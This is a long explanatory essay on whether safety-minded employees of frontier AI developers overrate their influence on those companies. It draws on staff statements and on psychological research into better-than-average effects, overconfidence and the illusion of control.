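# Overestimating one's own positive influence inside a risky organization

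## What it means to have influence inside an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Some employees of these companies think the systems could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and some took the job partly for that reason. They usually reason that the company will build the systems anyway, and that the work will be safer if they are there. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly expressed a modest version of this view in September 2026, when he wrote that he does his job in the hope that it will lower the chance of such outcomes.

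The belief may well be true of some people who hold it. But it requires them to judge their own importance, and psychologists have documented for decades the mistakes people make when they do this.

### Why the staff call their own work dangerous

Marks and Evan Hubinger were both responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and was not clearly on track to have one. He called the risk from existing models low, GDN Online reported, but worried about later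 systems that improve themselves.

Marks leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Writing in a personal capacity, he said that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something about as bad, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are more concerned. Developers have methods that nudge models towards better behavior, but none that reliably align them. He gave two reasons why the companies carry on: commercial incentives, and a belief that they are racing less responsible developers. Companies that hold this belief reason the same way as the individual employee, who thinks that the technology will arrive anyway and will be safer if people like them build it.

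Nobody can check a figure like Hubinger's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and that many readers took the post for a blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. But people who joined these companies had published similar estimates when no listing was weeks away, which counts against the marketing theory. The people deciding whether to join or stay hold these views themselves, and by their own estimates a real reduction in risk would be worth a great deal, though whether even a tiny one would be enough is a separate question. Any increase in risk would also be serious by those estimates, and an employee can contribute to one.

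### The claims inside the belief

"Safer with me there" sounds like one claim. It contains at least five:

1. The person differs from whoever would otherwise hold the job, in some way that matters for safety.
2. Occasions will arise on which that difference could change something.
3. The person will act on those occasions, even when acting might cost a promotion, a friendship or the job.
4. Acting will work.
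5. The gain will exceed whatever the person's ordinary work adds to the danger.

Someone can be confident of each claim and still have little reason to be confident of all of them together. Suppose an applicant gives each of the first four claims a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 24%, before subtracting anything for added danger. This estimate can be too low, because a career offers more than one opportunity. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give roughly a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But attempts inside a single company are rarely independent. An executive who overrules an objection to protect a launch date will probably overrule the next one for the same reason.

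The opening clause, "the company will build this anyway", also needs care. People who work on making models more capable sometimes argue that they do no harm, since another engineer would have done the same work. By the same reasoning, another researcher would have done much of the safety work too. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024), from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues against the engineers' argument. A job offer is evidence that the company expects better work from this person than from the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that talent is scarce. If the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. A person can consistently claim to be replaceable as an engineer and irreplaceable as a voice for safety, because two applicants may write equally good code while only one of them worries about what it is for. The case for that person's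 influence then depends entirely on what they do about that concern.

### Counterfactual influence, and how large it is

A person's counterfactual influence is the difference between what the organization does with them in the job and what it would have done if someone else had taken the job or it had stayed empty. This is usually smaller than the person's visible output. For example, a researcher might design a test for dangerous behavior that the company runs on every new model. If the runner-up for the job would have built much the same test two months later, the researcher's counterfactual influence is two months of testing. If nobody else would have thought of the test, their influence is all of the testing, plus whatever the company does differently because of the results.

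Effects also come in very different sizes.

A procedural change improves a rule or a document. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained that he was joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out the character and conduct of its Claude models. If that document turns out better than it would have without him, he has made a procedural change.

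A decision change means that one particular decision comes out differently. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formal authority to halt a model's release. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had once worked at the company, joined the nonprofit board and this committee in September 2026. His presence would produce a decision change if it led the committee to hold back a model it would otherwise have allowed.

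A course change alters the organization's overall direction or pace. In Carlsmith's example, Anthropic drops out of the race and turns to advocacy, or to alignment research that it gives away. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should do this, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

People who say that a company is safer because they work there seldom say which kind of influence they mean, and it is easy to confuse one kind with another. Someone who has tightened a testing protocol has good evidence that they can tighten others, but little evidence that they could stop a launch, and even less that they could slow the company down.

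Christiano's announcement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), shows how hard it is to be specific in advance about one's influence. He put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three, and wrote that the industry was not on track to bring this down to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. One reader asked a counterfactual question that anyone weighing such a job could also ask: what had not been done so far that would get done now that he was on the board?

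### The argument over joining

80,000 Hours' verdict on working at an AI developer is "it's complicated". On the favorable side, some jobs at these companies aim directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as alignment research, safety policy design, and security work to prevent model theft. Insiders have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would have elsewhere. Their findings can also reach deployed systems more directly, whereas an outside researcher has to hope that someone at the company reads the paper and acts on it. A responsible company could set standards that others copy. The experience is also valuable wherever the person goes next.

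80,000 Hours advises that wanting to change an AI company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason for taking a job there, though it can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways. It also warns that most jobs at these companies mainly speed up the development of powerful AI, and recommends avoiding those jobs unless the applicant has great trust in the leadership.

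Carlsmith reasons similarly. He gives AI a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and thinks Anthropic might play an important part in that. He joined anyway because he thought he was unusually well suited to a particular piece of work there and expected to learn a lot. He believes, without much confidence, that Anthropic is good for the world on balance, but he thinks whether he should work there depends instead on the effect of his own presence. He accepts that an employee should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. He is also wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would seriously hurt its business.

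In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), Holly Elmore tells people who joined a frontier company to influence it that they are deluded and should quit. Elmore, who wants a halt to the training of ever larger models until they are known to be safe, grants that the plan once made some sense, because a few safety-minded recruits might have shaped the companies' culture when the companies were small. She dates the change to around the release of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and were racing each other. She argues that one recruit cannot now change the direction of a company with a thousand people and duties to its investors, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way." When a reader asked what would happen if the safety-minded staff all left, she answered that almost nothing would change at the companies, while the people who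 had left would be free to speak plainly and press for regulation.

Other critics of joining stress how many things have to go right. The recruit must win a position with real power without losing their own judgment, push the organization against its commercial interest, and survive the backlash long enough to matter. Competition makes that push harder. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. If Benton is right about this, and Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, a recruit who hopes to persuade the leadership that AI is dangerous may find them already persuaded and still unwilling to slow down.

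In October 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged safety-minded employees to leave frontier AI companies. In Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he recalled playing down his colleagues' warnings for years, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could go on with work he loved. His account shows that knowing the subject well doesn't protect someone from this kind of self-deception, though it is only one man's account of himself and doesn't show that the staff of AI companies are doing the same.

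One reader thought Elmore's post was overstated and said the corruption it describes did not match their impression of the people involved. Another listed things an insider can do, such as steer the company at a critical moment, influence colleagues, and alert governments. Elmore's claim that nothing would change if the safety staff left is only an assertion, and so is the opposite claim that their presence keeps the companies in check.

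The two sides disagree less about influence than their tone suggests. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Carlsmith expects an ordinary employee to redirect a company. Their dispute with Elmore is mostly about whether safety research done inside a company does enough good to justify the help and respectability it gives the company, and whether the same people would do more good outside. A more recent 80,000 Hours page, *What should you do next?*, counts dozens of cases in which current and former staff have used their position to shape the future of AI, and names three from OpenAI. In one, employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained commitments from it. The other two concern people who left, one to work for the British government's AI Security Institute and one to found a forecasting group. Those two cases show that a job at a frontier developer can be useful, but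 they are poor evidence that either person made the company safer while working there.

### How a person can be wrong about their own influence

Suppose an engineer raised twenty safety objections last year and believes that ten of them changed something, when only four did. This is overestimation, or believing that one's performance, control or chance of success is higher than it is. If she also thinks she has more effect than nine out of ten colleagues, when half of them have more than she does, that is overplacement, or believing that one ranks higher relative to others than one does. If, relying only on memory, she is nearly certain that between nine and eleven objections succeeded, that is overprecision, or being more certain of an estimate than the evidence allows.

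These errors can occur separately. An engineer who remembers only three of her four successes underestimates herself, but she still overplaces herself if she assumes that her colleagues average one success when they average five.

People can check such judgments against how similar cases turned out. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a set of similar cases, called the reference class. If a company's staff had requested a launch delay forty times and the company had agreed twice, the base rate would be 5% and the reference class would be requests for delay at that company. The base rate depends on the class chosen. Christiano sits on a committee that can halt a release, so the record of junior researchers is a poor guide to his prospects, and the record of outside directors at large companies is probably a better one. The class must still include other people to provide a base rate,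 however tempting it is to keep narrowing it.

A commenter on Elmore's post suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them. They cannot all be right, because the total influence given within a group equals the total received. A few people can still give more influence than they receive, and this is probably the case in a company with a strong chief executive.

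Nearly all the psychological evidence is about bias in a population, which does not show that a given person is wrong. If 80 out of 100 employees place themselves in the more influential half, at least 30 of them are mistaken, but as many as 50 may be right. An employee who knows only that she is one of the 80 should put her chance of being right at no more than 50 in 80, or about 63%. To be more confident than that, she needs evidence other than her own sense of being influential, because the mistaken employees have that sense too.

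## Believing oneself better than the average colleague

An employee who believes that a company is safer with her there is comparing herself with her colleagues or with the runner-up who would otherwise have the job. Most people tend to rate themselves above their average peer. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect and have found it among students, professors, truck drivers and prisoners. But the effect is much stronger for some qualities than for others, and it often reverses on hard tasks. So how likely the employee is to overrate herself depends partly on which quality she thinks makes the difference.

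### Measuring the effect

*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) describes four ways to measure this effect. In the direct method, participants compare themselves with the average person on a single scale, such as "much less" to "much more" dependable. In the indirect method, they rate themselves and the average person separately, and the researcher subtracts one rating from the other. In the forced-choice method, they say only whether they are above or below average. In the percentile method, they estimate what percentage of a group they equal or outdo.

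The percentile method gives the clearest evidence of error. When people are asked only whether they are above average, more than half of them can truly be. If nine of ten engineers each caught five security flaws last year and the tenth caught none, the average is 4.5, and the nine who call themselves above average are correct. But no more than half of a group can be above its median. If a representative group of people put themselves at the 70th percentile on average, some of them must be wrong.

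In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) repeated the most famous percentile study, Svenson's 1981 experiment on driving, with 1,203 Americans. They asked participants to compare themselves with other drivers in their state. More than 90% thought they drove more safely than the median driver. On a scale like Svenson's, which had no option for exactly average, 91% thought they were more skillful than the median driver. When the researchers added that option, 15% chose it, 78% still put themselves above the median, and about 7% put themselves below.

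### How large it is, and for which qualities

Zell and colleagues pooled 291 samples from 124 articles, with more than 950,000 participants. They measured the effect as dz, which is the average self-rating minus the midpoint of the scale (or minus the average rating of others), divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. Overall, dz was 0.78, which is large by the usual standards of psychology. The last column below converts each result into the share of people who would rate themselves above the midpoint if the ratings followed a bell curve.

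| Group of studies | dz | Share above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 0.78 | 78% |
| Personality traits | 0.89 | 81% |
| Abilities | 0.51 | 69% |
| Easy abilities | 1.10 | 86% |
| Hard abilities | −0.52 | 30% |
| European Americans (matched samples) | 0.98 | 84% |
| East Asians (matched samples) | 0.40 | 66% |

The effect was 0.62 in percentile studies and 0.91 in studies that used the direct method. Because journals may prefer striking results, Zell and colleagues also recalculated the effect under several assumptions about unpublished studies. Most of these barely changed it, and even the harshest left an overall effect of 0.50. For abilities, however, the harshest assumption reduced the effect from 0.51 to 0.09. The evidence that people overrate their character is therefore stronger than the evidence that they overrate their skills.

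The cultural difference in the table comes from 11 studies that tested both groups in the same way, but across the whole collection Zell and colleagues found no significant difference. In three of the 11 studies, they could separate individualistic traits, such as independence, from collectivistic ones, such as loyalty and cooperation. East Asian participants showed a much smaller effect than European Americans on the individualistic traits, but about the same effect on the collectivistic ones (1.03 against 0.96). Three studies are not many, but they give little reason to think that East Asian employees are less prone to overrate their devotion to a common cause.

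People seem to believe these ratings. They will bet money on outranking others, and they still show the bias when paid to be accurate. The bias probably comes partly from a wish to think well of oneself, since in one experiment it was larger among participants who had just received bad news about their intelligence. But it also arises without vanity, because people asked to compare themselves with others mostly think about their own ability and forget to consider how good the others are.

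People tend to place themselves above average on easy tasks and below average on hard ones, because they judge by their own skill and largely ignore other people's. In *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022) repeated a 1999 study by Kruger. Participants placed themselves on average at the 71st percentile for using a computer mouse and the 65th for driving, but at the 41st for chess and the 32nd for juggling. Nearly everyone is bad at juggling, so being bad at it does not put anyone below average. Participants' ratings of their own skill predicted where they placed themselves, and their ratings of other people's skill added almost nothing to the prediction. When separate groups were given easier and harder versions of each task, participants put themselves at the 66th percentile for driving an automatic car in their own country, and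 at the 41st for driving a manual car abroad on the other side of the road.

### Moral traits

People are more likely to overrate their honesty than their juggling, because most think they are honest and few can check how honest others are. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) had 270 adults rate themselves and the average person from 1 to 7 on 30 traits. Ten traits concerned morality, ten agency (competence and drive), and ten sociability. Participants rated themselves 6.1 for trustworthiness and the average person 4.3, but for being sociable they rated themselves only 4.3 and the average person 5.0.

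A gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate the average person is not always a mistake. Someone who knows her own character well and strangers hardly at all can sensibly rate the strangers closer to the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay tried to separate this defensible caution from real inflation by measuring how much people's descriptions of themselves resembled one another. The more alike the descriptions are, the more each person should expect others to be like her, and the smaller the gap she can justify.

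Almost all participants claimed to be honest, fair and trustworthy, so they resembled one another most on the moral traits. Yet they did not credit the average person with these virtues. Tappin and McKay classed nearly the whole gap between how moral participants judged themselves and the average person to be as irrational, and found that 90% of participants inflated their moral qualities by this measure. The figure was 81% for agency and 50% for sociability, the latter as expected if people erred in both directions equally often.

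The benchmark here is people's ratings of themselves, not their behavior. The average person may in fact deserve a 4.3 for trustworthiness, in which case participants judged others correctly and overrated only themselves. Either way, the typical participant claimed to be better than the typical person, which cannot be true. Tappin and McKay also mention a possible benefit of underrating others, since trusting a cheat can do more harm than doubting an honest stranger. That might excuse underrating people in general, but it does not help someone who needs to know what her replacement would do.

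Feeling morally superior is also a poor guide to conduct. Tappin and McKay, in *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, recruited about 825 people for each of two studies and had them play games with real but very small sums. In one game, a player could send up to 20 cents to a stranger. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the stranger decided how much to return. In the other, a player received 30 cents and could share it with someone who had nothing. Participants who felt more superior were no more trusting, trustworthy or generous than the rest. The stakes were trivial, and other experiments have given different results. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, for example, cites one in which people behaved more morally after criticizing someone else. But neither of the two studies gives reason to expect that an employee who is convinced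 her ethics are superior will act on them.

### Overrating oneself while feeling below average

Someone can overestimate her own performance and still think she is worse than her colleagues. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy show that even a careful reasoner will do both on a task that proves harder than she expected. They attribute this to people knowing little about their own performance and even less about other people's.

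A person is about to take a ten-question quiz. Her score is the sum of S, which reflects how easy the quiz is for everybody, and L, which is how much better or worse she does than others through skill or luck. Before the quiz, she expects the average score to be m, the prior mean, and L to be zero, so she does not start out thinking she is better than anyone else. She is uncertain about both S and L, and their variances (measures of how widely their possible values spread) are vS and vL. After the quiz, her estimate of her score equals her true score plus a random error with variance vE.

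How far should this feeling change her estimate? Its total variance is vS + vL + vE, because it can be high or low on account of the quiz, of her own performance, or of error. In estimating her own score, she should discount only the error. In estimating another person's score, she should also discount L, since her own skill or luck tells her nothing about theirs. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the prior mean and the feeling, with these weights on the prior mean:

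- for her own score, vE / (vS + vL + vE)
- for another person's score, (vL + vE) / (vS + vL + vE)

The rest of the weight goes on the feeling. The weight on what she expected before the quiz is always larger for others than for herself, so her estimate of them stays closer to that expectation. (Moore and Healy's article prints the larger weight in the formula for one's own score, but it belongs in the formula for others' scores.)

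Suppose the prior mean is 5, with vS = 4, vL = 2 and vE = 2. The variances add up to 8, so the prior mean has a weight of 2/8, or ¼, in her estimate of her own score and 4/8, or ½, in her estimate of another person's. The quiz is very hard, and her true score is 1. If her feeling is accurate, she estimates her own score at ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2 and another person's at ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3. Her estimate of her own score is twice the true value, but she also thinks she did worse than others. If everyone scored about 1, she is wrong about that too.

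On an easy quiz, the errors reverse. She scores 9 but estimates 8 for herself and 7 for others, so she underestimates her own score and still thinks she did better than they did.

Moore and Healy tested the model on 82 students, who each took 18 quizzes and earned more for ranking high and for predicting scores accurately. On the hard quizzes, the students got an average of 0.71 out of ten questions right but believed they had got 1.50. They also underestimated how well they did relative to a randomly chosen earlier participant, by 1.36 questions. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores by 0.22 questions and overestimated how well they did relative to the other participant by 0.48. They saw their true results after every round, but their estimates of their own scores did not steadily improve.

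The model's predictions about how people compare themselves with others have not always held up. Grieco and Hogarth (2008), in *Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance*, ran four experiments with about 60 people each. Participants took a 20-question quiz and estimated their scores. Then they chose between a gamble with a 50% chance of winning and a gamble whose chance of winning equaled their percentile rank on the quiz. Anyone who thought she was in the top half should have bet on her rank. In the first experiment, the group with the hard quiz overestimated their scores by 2.4 questions and the group with the easy quiz underestimated theirs by 1.9, as the model predicts. But neither group particularly favored or avoided betting on their rank. The people with the hard quiz became less willing to do so only after they learned their actual scores.

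In the last experiment, participants had to rank four options instead of choosing between two. Both the hard-quiz and easy-quiz groups then avoided betting on their rank. How people place themselves therefore seems to depend a good deal on how researchers ask the question. People who took the hard quiz overestimated their performance in all four experiments, but on average they did not overplace themselves in any of them.

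### Caring more, and changing decisions

The belief that a company is safer with a particular person there rests partly on a claim about her character and partly on one about what she can achieve, and these results affect the two claims differently.

The belief "I care more than my replacement would" is about a moral trait. According to Zell and colleagues, the better-than-average effect is also larger for qualities that are vague and hard to verify, apparently because people define them to suit themselves. Caring about safety is such a quality. An engineer who objects in meetings may see objecting as the mark of someone who cares. A colleague who spends her weekends improving a test for dangerous behavior may see that work as the mark instead, so each cares more than the other by her own definition.

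A safety researcher may well care more about catastrophe than the average employee of her company. But her counterfactual influence depends on a more demanding comparison, with the applicant for a safety position who would otherwise have taken her job. Suppose the company picks the best researcher among the finalists, and research skill is unrelated to how much a finalist cares. Then the person hired is as likely to care less than the runner-up as to care more. 80,000 Hours reads the job offer as a sign of better expected work, but it is a sign of greater concern only if the company selected for that.

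Changing a company's decisions is probably a hard task for most employees, and for hard tasks the model predicts overestimation without overplacement. The figures from the quiz can stand for objections to a company's plans. An employee who expected five of every ten objections to succeed, but succeeds with only one, will believe that she succeeds with two and that her colleagues succeed with three. She will seem and feel modest because she ranks herself below her colleagues, but she will still believe that she has twice as much influence as she does.

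She also gets worse feedback than the quiz taker, because nobody marks her objections right or wrong. If a launch slips, she may never hear why, so she may wrongly credit her objection or fail to notice that it worked. In the model, poorer feedback means a larger vE. If vE is 10 instead of 2 and all else stays the same, the weight on the prior mean rises to 10/16 in her estimate of herself and 12/16 in her estimate of her colleagues. She now estimates 3.5 successes for herself and 4 for her colleagues, when the truth is still 1. Her overestimate of herself has grown from 1 objection to 2.5, and she feels almost equal to her colleagues.

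All of this depends on the expectation she started with. A "hard" task in the model is one that turns out harder than the person expected. Someone who arrived believing that no objection succeeds, and who then succeeded with one in ten, would underestimate herself. An applicant has no experience in the job to weigh against her expectation, so her estimate of her future influence is that expectation. She is also likely to be too sure of it. When Moore and Healy's students predicted scores before a quiz, the ranges in which they had about 90% confidence contained the true score only 55% of the time. After the quiz, their ranges contained it 86% of the time.

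Smaller effects may follow the opposite pattern. Many employees manage to improve a document or a testing procedure, and this may well prove easier than they expected. In that case, the model predicts that they will underrate how much they have improved but believe they contribute more than their colleagues. An employee could therefore consider herself unusually useful when she thinks about the company's documents and unusually powerless when she thinks about its launches, even if she doesn't really differ from her colleagues in either respect. This is extrapolated from quizzes and from Korbmacher and colleagues' finding about easy and difficult driving, and no study has tested it on the staff of AI companies.

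### When a high opinion of oneself is right

People who all overrate themselves can still be ranked correctly by their self-ratings. If everyone on a team rated their own diligence 20 points too high, the most diligent person would still have the highest rating. The self-ratings of Koppel and colleagues' drivers could be read this way. Half of the drivers put themselves above roughly the 75th percentile for safety. If they were typical of drivers in their states and their ratings were in the right order, a driver who claimed the 75th percentile was about average, and one who claimed the 95th was safer than most.

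In practice, ranking people by their self-ratings only partly matches ranking them by ability. Zell and colleagues cite a synthesis of 22 meta-analyses in which people's ratings of their own abilities correlated at 0.29 with objective measures of performance, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 none. A high self-rating is therefore weak evidence of high ability.

Some people really are above average and know it. In *The End of Overconfidence*, Krueger and Heck recommend separating them from people who wrongly place themselves high, because only the second group is overconfident. Their simulation of 5,000 people also shows why the pattern in Moore and Healy's model should be applied to individuals with care. When they averaged people at each level of true score, overestimation and overplacement moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.98. Across individuals, the correlation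 was 0.25, because someone with an inflated view of her own performance will tend both to overestimate it and to rank it too high. So employees as a group may not overplace their power to change decisions, but the individuals who most overestimate it probably do.

The strongest evidence against assuming that employees overrate their influence comes from research on influence itself. In *Knowing your place* (2006), Cameron Anderson and colleagues compared how people in face-to-face groups rated their own status with how other members rated it. They defined status as the prominence, respect and influence a person has in others' eyes. People judged their own status very accurately, and when they erred, they tended to be too humble. Those who overrated their status were less accepted by the group. Anderson and colleagues argue that people stay accurate because claiming more status than the group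 grants can damage their place in it, a risk that drivers don't face when they overrate their driving.

An employee can therefore put some trust in her sense of how seriously her team takes her, and more than in her sense that she is unusually ethical. But a team's respect doesn't necessarily change what the company does. Anderson and colleagues compared people's views of their own standing with the opinions of group members. They didn't test whether the group would have decided differently without that person, and they studied only face-to-face groups. A researcher may be right that her team listens to her and still not know whether the executives who set launch dates have read her memo.

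Underestimating one's standing is also harmful. Anderson and Spataro (2005) argue in *Misperceiving Your Place* that people who do so fail to use influence they have and may eventually lose their standing. An employee who wrongly concludes that nobody listens to her may stop raising objections that would have succeeded.

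## Believing one controls more than one does

Even an employee whose team respects her may think she delayed a launch when the company was waiting for a contractor to finish. Psychologists call this the illusion of control, in which people believe they affect an outcome more than they do. But one of the experiments that made the idea famous has held up badly, and people who have a lot of control tend to underestimate how much they have.

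### Langer's lotteries

In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer reported six studies of games of chance. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the best known. Office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket, which was a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven of them picked their own card, and 26 took the card the experimenter gave them. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Workers who had picked their card wanted $8.67 on average, while the others wanted $1.96, even though every ticket had the same chance of winning.

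In another study, Langer varied people's involvement with their lottery ticket. Some learned its three numbers one at a time over successive days, and others learned them all at once. Everyone could then swap the ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who learned their numbers one at a time, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Langer concluded that people treat chance as skill when a game gives them choice, involvement, competition or familiar materials. Clark and Wohl point out that people may also keep a ticket because they feel they own it, have already invested in it, or dread seeing it win after they give it up. An employee might stay in a job that gives them little influence for any of these reasons.

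Langer and Roth also tested the effect of early success. Students guessed the results of 30 coin tosses, which the experimenters had secretly rigged so that everyone guessed right 15 times. Those who won mostly at the start rated their ability to predict tosses higher than those who won mostly at the end. In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2022), Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 289 people. One group won seven of the first eight tosses and another won two. Afterwards, the early winners remembered about 1.5 more correct guesses than the early losers, and expected about six more in the next 100 tosses.

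These effects were weaker than the earlier research had suggested. Of the five questions Eben and colleagues asked, only the one about past guesses showed a statistically significant difference between early winners and early losers. Their largest effect, 0.49 standard deviations, came from adding the five answers together, which they had not planned to do. Four similar earlier experiments had averaged 0.89. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an online record of attempts to repeat the study, lists their attempt as successful and their follow-up as mixed. Still, an employee whose first few objections happen to succeed should be wary of what she concludes from them.

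People may also hold on to a false sense of control because it is comforting. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on panic. Some had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas. The dial did nothing, but those patients panicked less. Someone frightened of what her company is building might get similar relief from believing that she can influence it.

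### The button and the light

In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave students a task with a measurable right answer. According to *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, students chose on each trial whether to press a button, and a light either came on or stayed off. At the end, they estimated how much control they had had over the light, which in some versions of the task was none.

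In these tasks, researchers measure control as ΔP, the chance of the outcome when a person acts minus its chance when she doesn't. If the light comes on in 75% of trials with a press and 75% of trials without one, ΔP is zero. ΔP measures counterfactual influence on a small scale.

Students who were not depressed claimed control they didn't have over a light, especially when it came on often or when they wanted it to. Later experiments found the same pattern. According to *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, people with no control over an outcome judge their control to be close to zero when the outcome is rare, but moderate when it is common.

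The same thing could easily happen at work. Suppose a safety engineer reviews 40 launches and objects to 20 of them. The company delays 15 of those 20, which looks like a success rate of 75%. But it also delays 15 of the 20 launches she didn't object to, because launches at this company usually slip. If the two sets of launches are otherwise alike, her objections have changed nothing. She is likely to remember the 15 delays that followed an objection and overlook the other 15. If she objects to every launch, she has no launches to compare them with. Clark and Wohl report that the illusion is stronger when people act often and succeed often, and weaker when instructions encourage them to think analytically.

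Alloy and Abramson's best-known claim was that mildly depressed students judged their lack of control more accurately, an effect later named depressive realism. Later research has given it little support. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* reports that Michael Moore and David Fresco pooled the research in 2012 and found that depressed and non-depressed people overestimated their control by similar amounts (0.53 and 0.60 standard deviations). A team that repeated the button task in 2022 also found no greater realism among depressed people, although Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* reported the objection that the team had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings. A safety researcher who is gloomy about AI therefore has no particular reason to think her gloom protects her from overestimating her own control.

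Stefan and David (2013), in *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, combined the experiments on the illusion and found a moderate to large average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). But the experiments measured very different things, and Stefan and David thought they might not all be studying the same phenomenon.

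### Whether choosing creates the illusion

The experiment with office workers' football cards is the weakest part of the evidence. In 1995, Kühberger and colleagues reported four failed attempts to reproduce the effect of choosing a ticket. They suspected that the few published successes were exceptions among many unpublished failures, though they allowed that the effect might exist and be very unstable.

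*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. The researchers had expected choice to have a robust effect. In the first experiment, participants either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and then rated their chance of winning from 1 to 9. Choosers averaged 5.49 and the others 5.45. Eight more experiments, with bets, a roulette wheel and identical-looking chocolates, also found no effect of choice.

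To test whether these measures were too crude to detect an effect, Klusowski and colleagues ran a lottery in which choosing sometimes improved the odds. When the six numbers had different chances of winning, from 10% to 60%, choosers bet 25 cents on average and non-choosers 20 cents. When every number had a 35% chance, both groups bet 18 cents. So the measure could detect an effect, and people raised their bets only when choosing gave them an advantage.

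Choosers did sometimes appear more confident when the researchers asked for exact probabilities. In one experiment, a computer hid $1 in one of three boxes. Participants who chose a box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, and those who were assigned one gave it 32.1%. Klusowski and colleagues explain that this gap can appear even if choosing doesn't change anyone's estimate, because people tend to choose a box they already favor. Suppose that before the game, 30% of people think the middle box has a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, while everyone else thinks the boxes are equally likely. If people choose, the first group takes the middle box, and the average estimate for a chosen box is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 33.3%, or about 38%. If the computer assigns boxes at random, the first group gets the middle box a third of the time, and the average estimate is 33.3%.

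To test this explanation, researchers asked some people in the last two experiments for their estimates before they had a box. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, then repeated the final experiment with about five times as many participants. The table shows the share of people who thought the boxes had unequal chances, even though they had been told the chances were equal.

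| Experiment | Before getting a box | After choosing one | After receiving one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klusowski and colleagues (598 people) | 24% | 19% | 36% |
| Monson and colleagues (3,064 people) | 21% | 22% | 22% |

The middle column isn't the highest in either row, though it should be if choosing created the illusion. Monson and colleagues found that people who scored high on a test of superstition or had gambling problems were more likely to hold these beliefs.

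Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little, but they think Langer's idea still holds. People who pick their children's birthdays as lottery numbers already believe those numbers are special, and Langer treated choice as only one of several things that make a game feel like more than chance. Klusowski and colleagues say they did not test involvement, competition or familiarity.

Klusowski and colleagues' explanation applies to people who choose a job for its influence. Someone who thinks that one person can't affect an AI developer is less likely to join one for safety reasons, so the staff who did join for those reasons would be unusually confident even if the job itself had no effect on their confidence. Choosing between employers can have a similar result. Suppose an applicant has three offers, and would in fact change one decision in five years at any of the three companies.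 She guesses none at the first, one at the second and two at the third. Her guesses are right on average, but if she chooses the job where she expects the most influence, she takes the third and expects twice as much as she will have. They cite a 2018 paper by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, which found that this kind of selection can produce overoptimism that looks like wishful thinking.

### Underrating control

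When people have no control over something, they can overestimate their control but can't underestimate it. Experiments with lotteries or disconnected buttons therefore can't detect underestimates. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore made this criticism in 2011 and tested what happens when people do have control. In one experiment, participants clicked a mouse to change the color of a screen (summarized in Collins 2016, *The illusion of the illusion of control*). People whose clicks worked 0% or 15% of the time tended to overestimate their control, those whose clicks worked 85% of the time underestimated it, and those whose clicks always worked judged it correctly.

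Imperfect information can explain both errors, as it does in Moore and Healy's model. Someone unsure how much control she has guesses somewhere in the middle, which is too high if she has little and too low if she has a lot.

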